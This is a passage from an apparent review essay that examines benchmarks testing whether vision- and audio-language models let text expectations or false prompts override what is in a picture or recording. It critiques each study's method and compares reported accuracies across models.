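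Ten of the eleven models were right on fewer than 9% of these questions, but their wrong answers were not all invented speech. Pengi (2023), which scored 0%, answered "static" in the example. That answer seems reasonable, but the researchers did not mark it correct.

The one high score is also suspect. Llama-Omni2 (2025) was right 99.9% of the time, but in the example it replied that it had no access to the recording. If most of its answers were like that, it scored well by declining to answer rather than by recognising noise.

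The models in HalluAudio did receive a recording, so the test is not strictly a blind run. The hiss is evidence that nobody is speaking, which makes the test closer to a case of text overriding sound than anything in Phantom-0. But an encoder trained mainly to transcribe speech may represent noise poorly, and the question assumes there is a speaker. Asking first whether anyone is speaking would separate these two explanations.

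Another 172 questions ask what a man or woman says when the recording has no such speaker. Kimi-Audio (2025) was right on 82.6% of these, but on only 8.4% of the questions about noise. GPT-4o Audio scored 3.5% and 6.0%, respectively. Kimi-Audio's results suggest that a model can reject one false assumption about a recording and still accept another.

### The same answer with and without the picture

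Asadi and colleagues propose using blind runs as a routine check. If a model's answers to a type of question hardly change when the image is removed, the model is not basing them on the image. In a companion study, they applied this check to a system that combines several models to diagnose heart disease. The system compares each model's answers with and without the image. They report that this comparison reduced the system's overall mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

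Comparing a model's answers with and without the image is a good way to catch a failed upload. It's less informative about a single answer to a real picture, because a model that reports a stove in a kitchen with and without the photograph may be right both times. The comparison is more informative when the picture contradicts the expected answer.

Asadi and colleagues published 20 Phantom-0 examples, none of them about a person's emotions, but researchers could use the same method to test whether models invent tears. They could give a model the sentence "The man in the video is sad" and ask it to describe his face, first without the video and then with a clip in which his cheeks are clearly dry.

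Suppose the model reported tears in 60% of the runs without the clip and 10% of the runs with it. The clip would have cut the odds of reporting tears from 3:2 to 1:9, a factor of 13.5. The prior would be strong, but the clip would usually overcome it. If the rate stayed at 60% with the clip, the clip would have had no effect on the answer, either because the text overrode what the encoder had captured or because the encoder never captured that the cheeks were dry.

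## Pictures that contradict what text leads a model to expect

If a model is given a picture of a red banana and answers that the banana is yellow, the answer can't have come from the picture unless the model misread the colour. Conflict tests like this one test the claim that text overrides visual evidence more directly than blind runs do, because the input contains evidence against the expected answer.

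A wrong answer about a picture that contradicts the text prior shows that the prior overrode the visual evidence only if the model registered the contradicting detail and gave the answer that text predicts, and few tests check both conditions.

### One question, three pictures

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built a conflict test called ViLP from 300 questions with three pictures each. One question is "What's the tall animal with the longest neck shown?" The correct answer is a giraffe for one picture, as text would suggest, and an elephant or a camel for the other two, which were made with image generators.

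In one version of the test, each question follows a "distractor fact" that points to the expected answer. Models answer in a single word, which a program checks against a list of synonyms. The next table shows how often people and models were right.

| | Expected picture, with fact | Unexpected pictures, with fact | Unexpected pictures, no fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.7% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
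| GPT-4o (2024), no picture | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 91.0% | 66.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 84.3% | 70.0% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (2024) | 76.7% | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 81.0% | 35.3% | 41.5% |

Without a picture, GPT-4o nearly always gave the expected answer. When shown an unexpected picture, it answered correctly in about two thirds of cases, so in those cases it must have used the picture despite a strong expectation from text.

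The remaining third is harder to interpret because all wrong words are scored alike. A model that mistakes the camel for a horse loses as much as one that answers "giraffe". LLaVA-1.5-13B is a clearer example. It gave the answer in the distractor fact when that fact was included, and the correct answer when Luo and colleagues removed the fact.

The facts lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) on the unexpected pictures from 69.2% to 54.5% but raised GPT-4o's by ten points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fact makes the point of the question clearer. Answer format can also lower a score. Cambrian-8B (2024) scored 8.7%, mostly because its answers broke the one-word rule, and would have reached 47.9% if its longer correct answers had counted.

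### The Statue of Liberty with a sword

A model might also fail a conflict test because it doesn't know what is normal, can't recognise the object, or tends to avoid statements that contradict common sense. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) checks for these problems before it tests for the language prior. One item shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. At each stage, the model judges one true and one false statement, and it passes only if it gets both right.

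| Stage | What the model receives | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An ordinary picture of the statue, with instructions to use common sense | The statue is holding a torch | The statue is holding a sword |
| Perception | The picture with the sword | There is the Statue of Liberty | There is an umbrella |
| Commonsense bias | The same picture, plus a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword instead of a torch | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |
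| Language prior | The same picture without the sentence | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |

A model that passes the third stage but fails the fourth is willing to say that the statue holds a sword, but only when it can read this in the text. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the final score as

language-prior score = items passed at all four stages / items passed at the first three

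A higher score means less reliance on the prior. The full set has 302 such situations, on topics from diet to landmarks, and 2,274 unusual pictures. GPT-4 wrote the situations, DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and three graduate students voted on which to keep.

| Model | Knowledge | Perception | Commonsense bias | Language prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% |
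| OmniLMM 12B (2024) | 88.1% | 97.7% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B (2024) | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B (2023) | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% |

Across all items, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both passed the last stage about 21% of the time. Among items where they had passed the earlier checks, LLaVA passed almost three times as often as InstructBLIP. Many of LLaVA's failures across all items evidently had causes other than language priors.

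The perception stage often only required telling a prominent object from something absent, but LLaVA-1.5 7B (2023) failed every item, so it probably answered "true" or "false" regardless of the statement.

The perception stage is the weak point. In the Statue of Liberty item, it tests whether the model recognises the statue, but not whether it sees the sword that creates the conflict. The commonsense-bias stage doesn't test this either, because its text mentions the sword. A failure at the last stage could therefore mean that the text prior overrode what the model saw or that the model never saw the sword.

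Scores by topic suggest that models do better when the contradiction is easy to see. GPT-4o's language-prior score was 99.2% for unusual sizes, 69.7% for landmarks and 61.0% for weight. OmniLMM scored zero for weight. Lee and colleagues conclude that models lack a robust concept of physical properties such as weight. But weight can't be seen directly, so the model has to infer it from the rest of the picture, which is harder than noticing that something is the wrong size.

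### When the expectation is needed

A model could do well on ViLP and VLind-Bench by ignoring what is normal, but that would work poorly on ordinary photographs, where the expected answer is usually correct. *LanP* (Wu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) contains 170 photographs in which an object is blurred, obscured by rain or darkness, partly hidden, or very small, but can be inferred from its surroundings. In one, a moving train beside a platform is blurred. Each photograph has one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

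GPT-4o was correct on 87.1% of the photographs overall and 77.5% of those with partly hidden objects. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) scored 65.9% and 45.0%. Most of the 25 models scored below 50% on the partly hidden objects. Wu and colleagues conclude that many models' priors are too weak to help, and that developers should look for a balance instead of simply weakening them.

The failures don't establish that the priors are weak, though, because Wu and colleagues never measured them. Many of the partly hidden items involve counting. In one picture, a horse hides most of another, and the extra legs show that there are two. A model needs to know that horses have four legs, but it also has to see and count the legs. Models with larger language components generally did better, which fits the idea that stronger priors help, but larger models tend to be better at many things.

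How much a model should rely on its prior depends on how clearly the picture shows the answer, so no fixed weight suits every picture. Suppose a watermelon has an orange rind. A well-balanced model would answer "orange" if the picture is sharp, but shift to "green" as the picture becomes too dark to show colour, because "green" is then a reasonable guess.

Luo and colleagues came close to testing this when they shrank, blurred and pixelated the ViLP pictures. Accuracy on the unexpected pictures fell quickly, as it should. But accuracy on the expected pictures stayed at only about 50%, and GPT-4o did worse on them with a degraded picture than with none. If it had weighed the evidence well, it would have given the expected answer, as it did 92% of the time without a picture. It seems to have relied too little on the prior, perhaps because it misinterpreted the blurred shapes.

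### Expectations the model learned and suggestions in the prompt

"Text" can mean two different things in these tests. A model may have learned that the Statue of Liberty holds a torch, or the prompt may tell it so. ViLP's distractor facts combine the two. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, separated them, using about 790 groups of test items based on VLind-Bench and another collection of strange pictures. For the statue, their three levels would look like this:

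- Level 1: the picture shows a sword, and a neutral question asks what the statue is holding.
- Level 2: the picture shows the usual torch, and the prompt falsely states that it is a sword.
- Level 3: the picture shows a sword, and the prompt falsely states that it is a torch.

Only level 1 isolates the learned expectation. At level 2, the expectation matches the correct answer, and only the prompt contradicts it. At level 3, both the expectation and the prompt contradict the picture. Each cell lists accuracy on multiple-choice questions first, then accuracy on open questions.

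| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 92.1% / 80.5% | 78.8% / 71.2% | 95.4% / 77.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 77.5% / 68.5% | 83.1% / 78.5% | 77.2% / 65.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 66.2% / 62.3% | 59.6% / 64.6% | 55.0% / 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 80.5% / 73.5% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 82.5% / 63.3% |

These models are newer than those in ViLP and VLind-Bench, but they still made mistakes on unusual pictures with neutral questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when the prompt matched the expectation. For GPT-5.1, adding the false statement to an unusual picture made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3 Flash became slightly more accurate, possibly because the false statement drew attention to the detail in question.

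GPT-5.1 did best at level 2, where the pictures were ordinary. That explains the result more simply than the strong reliance on instructions that Wang, He and colleagues infer from it. The instructions at this level are misleading, so following them should have lowered the model's accuracy.

*V-FAT* also reports how often models gave the wrong answer that text favoured. On multiple-choice questions, 31.9% of all answers were of this kind and about 9% were other errors. On open questions, the shares were 17.1% and 33.3%, so only about a third of the errors were the kind that an overriding text expectation would produce. Listing the text-favoured answer among the options probably raised its share on multiple-choice questions. The breakdown implies lower accuracy than the main results, so it may cover only some of the models or questions.

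Khayatan and colleagues compared expectations and suggestions on everyday photographs, in a benchmark called HalluScope. They had asked models directly whether a baseball cap was in a picture without one, and then which logo the cap had. To choose the absent object, they used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two objects appear together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

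If bats appeared in 1% of pictures, caps in 4% and both in 0.4%, they would appear together ten times as often as chance predicts, and the PMI would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Khayatan and colleagues added up each candidate's scores with all the objects in a picture and chose the absent object with the highest total.

All five models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, did worse when the question assumed the object was there. InternVL3.5-8B (2025) fell from 64.9% to 41.6%, Molmo-7B-D (2024) from 61.2% to 29.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) from 86.8% to 59.3%. The suggestion apparently added to the error that the scene had already caused. However, the direct question doesn't isolate what a model learned from text, since a model could also learn from pictures which objects go together.

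### Describe the four waterlilies

The counting study in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the best check on whether a model saw the evidence. The researchers first asked "How many [objects] are there in the image?" and kept only the pictures a model counted correctly. They then asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the picture contained. In one example, the model correctly counted three waterlilies, but when asked to describe four, it described a fourth that wasn't there.

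| Model | Followed the false number | Gave the true number |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 42.6% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 56.5% | 37.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B (2025) | 64.1% | 30.5% |

The remaining answers contained no number. With two to four objects, the models usually didn't follow the prompt's false count, and most of their errors came when it was off by one. With more than four, they followed the prompt up to 80 or 90% of the time, however much it exaggerated the count, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

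This test meets both conditions for overriding, because the model had produced the right count from the same picture and its wrong answer was the number in the prompt. The researchers also reduced the effect by disabling a few attention heads, which would be hard to explain if the models couldn't count.

The probabilities behind the correct answers show that the models were confident in counts up to four and much less confident from five. A correct count of nine may have been only slightly more likely than eight or ten. This uncertainty is some reason to accept a number from a user who seems to know, but it could not justify answering fifty-nine for a picture of nine cats. Across pictures, lower confidence was only moderately associated with following the prompt in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, and barely associated with it in LLaVA-OneVision.

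The prompt in this study resembles what a confident but mistaken user might write. The study shows that text in the prompt can override a count the model is able to make, but it doesn't show that an expectation learned in training would do the same.

### More certainty, less visibility

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied the pressure from the prompt and the visibility of the object. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that doesn't usually belong there, and asked models whether it was present. The prompt was either neutral or began with a false statement that the object was not in the image, introduced by "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". The picture was the full scene, a crop showing the object with its neighbours, or a crop of the object alone.

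Four InternVL2.5 models (2024) were tested on all twelve combinations of statement and crop. They denied the object more often as the statement became more certain, regardless of the crop, and less often as the crop tightened, regardless of the statement. The two effects were roughly independent, which resembles Bayes' rule, where the text term and the evidence term add up in log odds.

For the wider comparison, Wang, Chen and colleagues used two scores. "PerceptionAbility" is 100 minus the percentage of objects a model denied with a neutral prompt, averaged over the two crops. "PriorRobust" is 100 minus the average of two areas under the curve of errors across the four prompts, one for denials and one for false reports of a typical object that had been edited out of the scene. If a model denied 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the objects as the statements became stronger, the area for denials would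 be (15 + 30 + 50)/3, or about 32% of the maximum.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 89.1 | 8.4 |

The closed models resisted false statements much better than the older open ones, although the two groups had similar PerceptionAbility. Size alone didn't help, as the two InternVL models show.

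Both scores partly reflect something other than what their names imply. The object is present in every crop, so a model that tends to answer yes will seem perceptive. InstructBLIP-7B answered yes to about 63% of all questions, which may explain its high score. PriorRobust also counts errors made under the neutral prompt, so a model that missed half the objects at every level would lose points even if the statements had no effect on it.

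A tight crop also removes the surroundings that make the object unusual, so some of the improvement could come from a weaker expectation rather than better visibility. Wang, Chen and colleagues' "contextual prior" is a sentence in the prompt, so their scale of certainty measures sensitivity to suggestion, as in the waterlily test.

### Four phrasings of a question about the same picture

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 pictures and their questions from existing benchmarks, then changed the questions while keeping the pictures fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new versions of each question. It based three at least partly on the original question or on smaller questions about the picture, and wrote the hardest from the picture alone so that the wording would reveal as little as possible.

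All eleven models did worst on this version. GPT-5 mini (2025) fell from 61.1% on the original questions to 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues report that open models fell furthest, but the open model Qwen3.5-9B (2026) had the highest score, 42.0%.

They then ran six open models without the pictures, and accuracy dropped to between 1% and 9%. Even on the original questions, models that had scored 40 to 69% with the pictures scored 5 to 9% without them. These scores are far below the blind scores that Asadi and colleagues found on multiple-choice benchmarks, where models can guess from the options.

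The blind run shows that the questions need the pictures, but not that models relied on text when they saw the pictures and still answered incorrectly. Nothing in these pictures contradicts an expectation, and the new questions are also harder. A language model rated the difficulty of the hardest version at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini wrote for that version, so even the model that wrote the questions often misread the pictures.

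### Are unusual pictures simply hard to see?

A ring-shaped soccer ball is rare in training images as well as in text. An image encoder trained only on round balls might represent it as round, and the language model would then report "sphere" without a text prior overriding the visual evidence. Generated pictures may also contain flaws that cause model errors.

Humans score nearly perfectly on ViLP, so its pictures are not ambiguous to people, but an encoder could still misread them. Luo and colleagues also tried more realistic pictures and found that these could make the task harder. If an artificial look had caused most of the errors, the more realistic pictures should have been easier.

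Wang, Chen and colleagues checked their edited pictures for visible traces such as abrupt edges and uneven lighting. In ten models, false reports of the removed object were not significantly more common when the traces were stronger. They repeated the test on 50 real photographs and found the same trends, although they had edited the typical objects out of these too.

HalluScope and the counting study avoid the problem because they don't need strange pictures. The counting study also confirms that each model could answer correctly from the picture in question, but its conflict comes from the prompt. For conflicts with learned expectations, the closest equivalent to this check is VLind-Bench's perception stage, which can miss the detail that matters. A better check would show the model only the statue's hand and ask what the hand is holding. If the model named the sword there but said "torch"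 when shown the whole statue in equal detail, poor vision would be an unlikely explanation for the error.

Another control comes from newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which answered 92.1% of *V-FAT*'s multiple-choice questions about unusual pictures correctly. At least one current model can therefore read most of the pictures. Based on its error rates, a learned expectation can have overridden the picture at most 7.9% of the time on those questions, and at most 19.5% of the time when the model answered in its own words.

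## Sound that contradicts the words

Speech carries both words and tone of voice. Suppose a woman says "Everything is going so well, I love it here" while crying. A model that used only the transcript of the recording would classify her as happy.

The speaker's words are part of the recording, so a model that uses them isn't ignoring the sound. They show what she claims about her life, but they are poor evidence of how her voice sounds. The model makes an error when it uses her words to answer a question about her voice.

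Researchers can also add text to the prompt that contradicts the recording, such as an altered transcript ("Everything is going so badly") or a false description ("The speaker sounds cheerful"). They call it text dominance when a model follows the words even though the sound should decide the answer. It would be a different error if the woman said something sad in a calm voice and the model reported sobbing because sad people often sob.

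### One wrong word in the transcript

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested altered transcripts on a large scale. The dataset, ALME, contains 57,602 conflicts in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Each pairs a short recording with a transcript in which one detail is wrong. In one, the speaker mentions "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the model must choose between "two" and "three". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears. The main measure is

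Text Dominance Ratio = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

If a model answered "two" in 20 of 100 such conflicts and "three" in 75, and gave invalid answers in the other five, its ratio would be 20/95, or 21%.

Some of these errors could occur because the model missed the relevant detail in the audio. With two choices, it would still guess correctly half the time, so an error rate of 2.8% on the recordings alone suggests that it missed the detail in about 5.6% of them. If it followed the transcript in all of those cases, its ratio would be 5.6%. The last column shows the result of this calculation for each model.

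| Model | Correct from the recording alone | Text Dominance Ratio | Ratio that missed details could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 97.2% | 16.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 92.7% | 23.2% | 14.6% |
| Ultravox v0.6 (2025) | 82.2% | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 77.9% | 63.2% | 44.2% |

All four models followed the transcript more often than missed audio details would explain. However, the calculation assumes that a model either detects a detail or misses it, and a model that detects one correctly but with low confidence may have some reason to follow the transcript.

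ALME's most useful feature is a control that replaces the sound with text. Whisper transcribed each recording, and the models received its transcript and the altered text, with the same instructions about which to trust. Gemini followed the altered text in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%. If the models had failed the main test because they ignored the instructions, or because the altered sentence was more plausible, they should have failed this one too.

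The control was easier than the main test because it used only the 53,747 items for which Whisper had transcribed the key detail correctly. But even if Gemini had followed the altered text on every excluded item in the main test, its ratio on the remaining items would have been about 10.6%.

Billa concludes that models can extract information from speech but have trouble weighing it against competing text. The evidence for this is strongest for Gemini, which answered more questions correctly from the recordings than from Whisper's transcripts (97.2% versus 93.9%). GPT-4o did better with the transcripts (96.2% versus 92.7%), so weaker speech comprehension may explain part of its gap.

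The ratio also depends on the language. Gemini's was 8.1% in English and 31.8% in Chinese, while Qwen2-Audio's was higher in English (69.2%) than in Chinese (56.2%).

### Trusting the transcript less

Billa then tried different instructions on Gemini, using 14,369 English and Japanese items.

| Instruction about the transcript | Text Dominance Ratio |
|---|---|
| It may contain errors | 19.0% |
| It is deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
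| Ignore it completely | 7.9% |
| It may contain errors, so transcribe the recording first | 33.0% |

Calling the transcript deliberately corrupted cut the ratio by 80%. Making the model transcribe the recording first raised it by 14 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 74%. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as "14%".)

Transcribing may have done harm because the altered transcript was already in the prompt. Once Gemini copies the wrong word into its own transcription, that word appears twice in the text from which it predicts the answer. This suggests that Gemini needed more than careful listening, which transcribing should have encouraged. Telling the model that the transcript is corrupted instead gives it a reason to rely on the transcript less.

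However, the 80% reduction may overstate how much the model relied on the sound. The question always concerns the altered detail and offers two answers, so when the prompt labels the transcript as corrupted, a model can pick the answer that isn't in the transcript without listening. Labelling some correct transcripts as corrupted would show whether Gemini did this.

Ultravox may have learned a similar shortcut when Billa trained its language model on some kinds of conflict. Its ratio on other kinds fell from 49.4% to 25.5%, but its accuracy from the recording alone also fell, from 80.1% to 56.3%, when guessing would score 50%. The model could barely answer from the recording, yet it was right in about three quarters of the conflicts. ALME's prompts include a warning only when the transcript has been altered, so the model may have learned to choose against the transcript whenever the warning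 appeared. Training only the part that connects the audio encoder to the language model raised the ratio to 75.9%.

### Cheerful words in a sad voice

ALME's questions concern what a speaker said. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, asked seven models about emotion in the voice, background sounds, and the speaker's age and gender. They used 2,756 clips, all with synthetic speech, and three levels of conflict. For the crying woman, the levels would look like this:

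- Level 1: she says the cheerful sentence in a sad voice, and the prompt only asks about her tone.
- Level 2: she says it in a cheerful voice, and the prompt falsely states that she sounds sad.
- Level 3: she says it in a sad voice, and the prompt falsely states that she sounds cheerful.

A judge model labels each answer as correct, as following the text, or as "other", which includes refusals and vague answers. Xiong and colleagues calculate two scores from these labels:

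sensitivity = share of items whose label changes between matching and conflicting audio

robustness = 2 × accuracy × sensitivity / (accuracy + sensitivity)

Models often had a sensitivity above 60% but a robustness below 20%. On level 1 questions about emotion, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) had a sensitivity of 89.0% but an accuracy of 6.1%, which gives a robustness of 11.4%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models detect changes in the voice but don't act on them.

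The scores can't establish this, because sensitivity measures changes in the judge's label, not in the model's answer. A model that can't hear tone at all might answer "happy" whenever the words are cheerful. The judge would label that answer correct when the voice is happy and text-following when the voice is sad. The label would change every time, so the model would have a sensitivity of 100%.

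A perfect model would be right both times, so its label would never change and its robustness would be zero. The formula also distorts comparisons between real models. On level 1 questions about age and gender, SALMONN (2023) had an accuracy of 72.8% and a robustness of 39.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 54.7% and a robustness of 47.1%. Accuracy is the better guide, and the next table gives it for levels 1, 2 and 3.

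| | Emotion | Background sound | Age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 6.1 / 15.9 / 0.1% | 4.3 / 6.2 / 1.3% | 54.7 / 52.2 / 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 2.7 / 1.3 / 0.0% | 4.3 / 10.1 / 1.0% | 37.9 / 30.6 / 23.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio (2024) | 0.4 / 1.3 / 0.0% | 0.7 / 2.4 / 0.0% | 0.9 / 0.0 / 3.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 14.6 / 19.2 / 3.4% | 7.9 / 9.1 / 2.3% | 66.4 / 8.2 / 31.9% |
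| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 6.0 / 25.9 / 0.1% | 14.3 / 29.8 / 7.9% | 71.1 / 47.8 / 32.8% |
| Humans (level 1 only) | 51.7% | 75.0% | 100% |

Guessing among the four emotions would score 25%, so the models' scores below that at level 1 mean something must have drawn them towards wrong answers. The obvious cause is the cheerful or angry words. The low scores don't show that the models detected the tone, which even people often got wrong.

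The results for age and gender are better evidence that text overrode the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 classified 66.4% of voices correctly when the spoken words suggested a different kind of speaker, but 8.2% when the words fit the voice and only the prompt was false.

### Did GPT-4o-Audio refuse to answer?

GPT-4o-Audio's near-zero accuracy could mean that it followed the text or that it declined to judge voices. Xiong and colleagues tested these two explanations for emotion. When the prompt stated the correct emotion, the model was right 93.6% of the time. When the prompt stated the wrong emotion, 94.8% of its answers followed the text at level 2 and 99.7% at level 3, so very few answers could have been refusals. At level 1, which has no such prompt, 64.7% of answers followed the spoken words and 34.3% were "other".

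The check doesn't cover age and gender. In that category, GPT-4o-Audio was right 0.9% of the time at level 1, while the other six models were right between 32.8% and 72.8% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio's sensitivity score suggests that many of its answers were refusals. If it had followed the words, its label would have changed in nearly every pair of clips, but it changed in only 35.8%. Hardly any of its answers to the conflicting clips were correct, so most of the unchanged labels were probably "other" both times. Roughly 60% of its answers may therefore have been refusals or too vague to score, and its result for age and gender shouldn't count as text dominance.

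### Can the models hear emotion at all?

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 questions about neutral sentences spoken with emotion, speech whose words and tone agree, sarcasm, and wordless sounds such as laughs and sighs.

For neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", models identified the emotion from the recording 16.5 to 34.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They often answered "neutral", which matched the words. But they also tended to answer "neutral" for the laughs and sighs, which contain no words. Their accuracy on those ranged from 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) to 22.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), below the 32.6% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

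Chen and colleagues conclude that models mostly transcribe instead of listening. The results for laughs and sighs suggest, more simply, that these models are bad at recognising emotion in sound. That weakness could also cause many of the "neutral" answers to spoken sentences.

Adding a written transcript to the neutral sentences gives better evidence for text dominance. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript contained only words already in the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%, so the effect isn't universal.

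*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) used a later test built on LISTEN's design and found that models followed conflicting text 78% of the time on average. The paper also checked whether each model could beat chance from the recording alone, but passing can take little ability. SALMONN passed for emotion with a score of 15.0%, where chance was 12.5%.

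Stronger models get more from the voice. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) compared original recordings with synthetic readings of the same words. On questions about properties such as emotion or the speaker's identity, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) was 27.7 points more accurate with the original recordings than with the synthetic readings, while 19 open models gained an average of 9.8 points. Most tests of conflict between sound and words used older or weaker models, so the best current models may have lower error rates.

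### False descriptions, written and spoken

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents MCR-Bench, which pairs recordings with true, false and irrelevant descriptions. The prompt warned that the description might be inaccurate but, unlike ALME's, did not tell the model to rely on the sound.

The accuracy of Qwen-Audio-Chat (2023) on questions about everyday sounds fell from 87.8% to 1.7% when the prompt included a false description. With an irrelevant description, accuracy was 87.9%, so adding text did not by itself cause the drop. This is a clear case of text dominance because the model could answer most of these questions from the sound. Text dominance is less clear for emotion, where the models answered only 24.5% to 49.9% of questions correctly without a description.

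The benchmark's Text Influence Rate for false descriptions is meant to measure the share of correct answers that become wrong. For Qwen-Audio-Chat it was 98.3%. The published formula divides by all samples, which would cap the rate at 87.8%, so the calculation must have divided by the initially correct answers.

Asking Qwen2-Audio to prioritise the audio raised its accuracy when given false descriptions only from 1.5% to 1.8%. Training it on 1,000 samples with mismatched text raised that accuracy to 42.1%, but on a kind of task that the training didn't include, accuracy rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%.

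The false description can also be part of the recording. In *One Waveform, Two Stories*, Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026) combined environmental sounds with spoken claims, such as a barking dog with a voice that mentions a siren. Five open models identified the sound 24.8 to 46.5 percentage points less often when the claim was false than when it was true. Part of that gap comes from true claims giving away the answer. Models also misjudged the order of two sounds when the speech came after both, so the voice can't have simply drowned them out.

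### False premises about speech, music and sounds

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) puts the false information into open-ended questions. It has 12,000 questions about 3,000 clips, divided equally among speech, music and other sounds. Half the questions concern the clip itself, and many of these assume something false, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half ask for related facts that the clip can't provide, such as which microphone someone used. A judge model counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains any unsupported claim, and its overall hallucination rates were close to those of human annotators.

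Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest hallucination rate of the ten models, 36.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash (2026) had a rate of 36.5%. Gemini hallucinated on 14.7% of the questions about speech, 40.4% of those about sounds and 54.4% of those about music. On questions about the content of the clip, its rates were 62.6% for sounds and 73.6% for music.

All ten models did best on speech and worst on music. Soi and colleagues suggest that words make a false premise easier to check. If so, much of the error on music comes from poor audio perception, which leaves the model with little evidence to contradict the question's premise.

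They also compared four forms of contrastive decoding on eight open models. At each step, these methods subtract the scores of a comparison run from the model's normal scores for the next word:

adjusted scores = γ × normal scores − δ × comparison scores

Here γ and δ set the weight of each run. The table shows the overall hallucination rates for three of the models.

| Method | Comparison run | Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | Kimi-Audio (2025) | MiMo-Audio (2025) |
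|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.1% | 50.5% | 74.8% |
| AAD | The same prompt without the recording | 35.9% | 32.8% | 56.0% |
| VCD | The recording with added noise | 38.3% | 49.3% | 74.5% |
| MTI | An instruction to ignore the recording, used only when the model is uncertain | 35.7% | 51.3% | 75.3% |
| DoLa | An earlier layer of the network | 38.5% | 45.9% | 76.7% |

AAD was the only method that lowered the rate for all eight models. Because it subtracts what the model would write without the recording, its success suggests that text expectations contributed to the errors. But it also lowered Kimi-Audio's rate from 32.2% to 15.5% on factual questions about sounds, including some that closer listening can't answer, such as which microphone someone used. AAD may therefore work partly by making models more likely to answer "I don't know." For Qwen2.5-Omni, it raised the rate on questions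 about the content of sound clips from 50.6% to 64.4%.

### Following a sentence or inventing a sob

ALME offers almost no evidence about learned expectations. Nothing in a model's training makes two daughters much more likely than three, so a model that answers "two" is taking the answer from the transcript. MCR-Bench also supplies the wrong answer in writing. Both studies show that text in the prompt can override what a model heard, but neither shows that a model would report a sob that isn't in the audio because the word "sad" led it to expect one.

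MISHAP-Bench is a little closer, because a model that accepts the premise may invent details to go with it, but the question still introduces the cat. EmoReAlM's questions about absent sounds use cues that suit an emotion, but they also name those cues.

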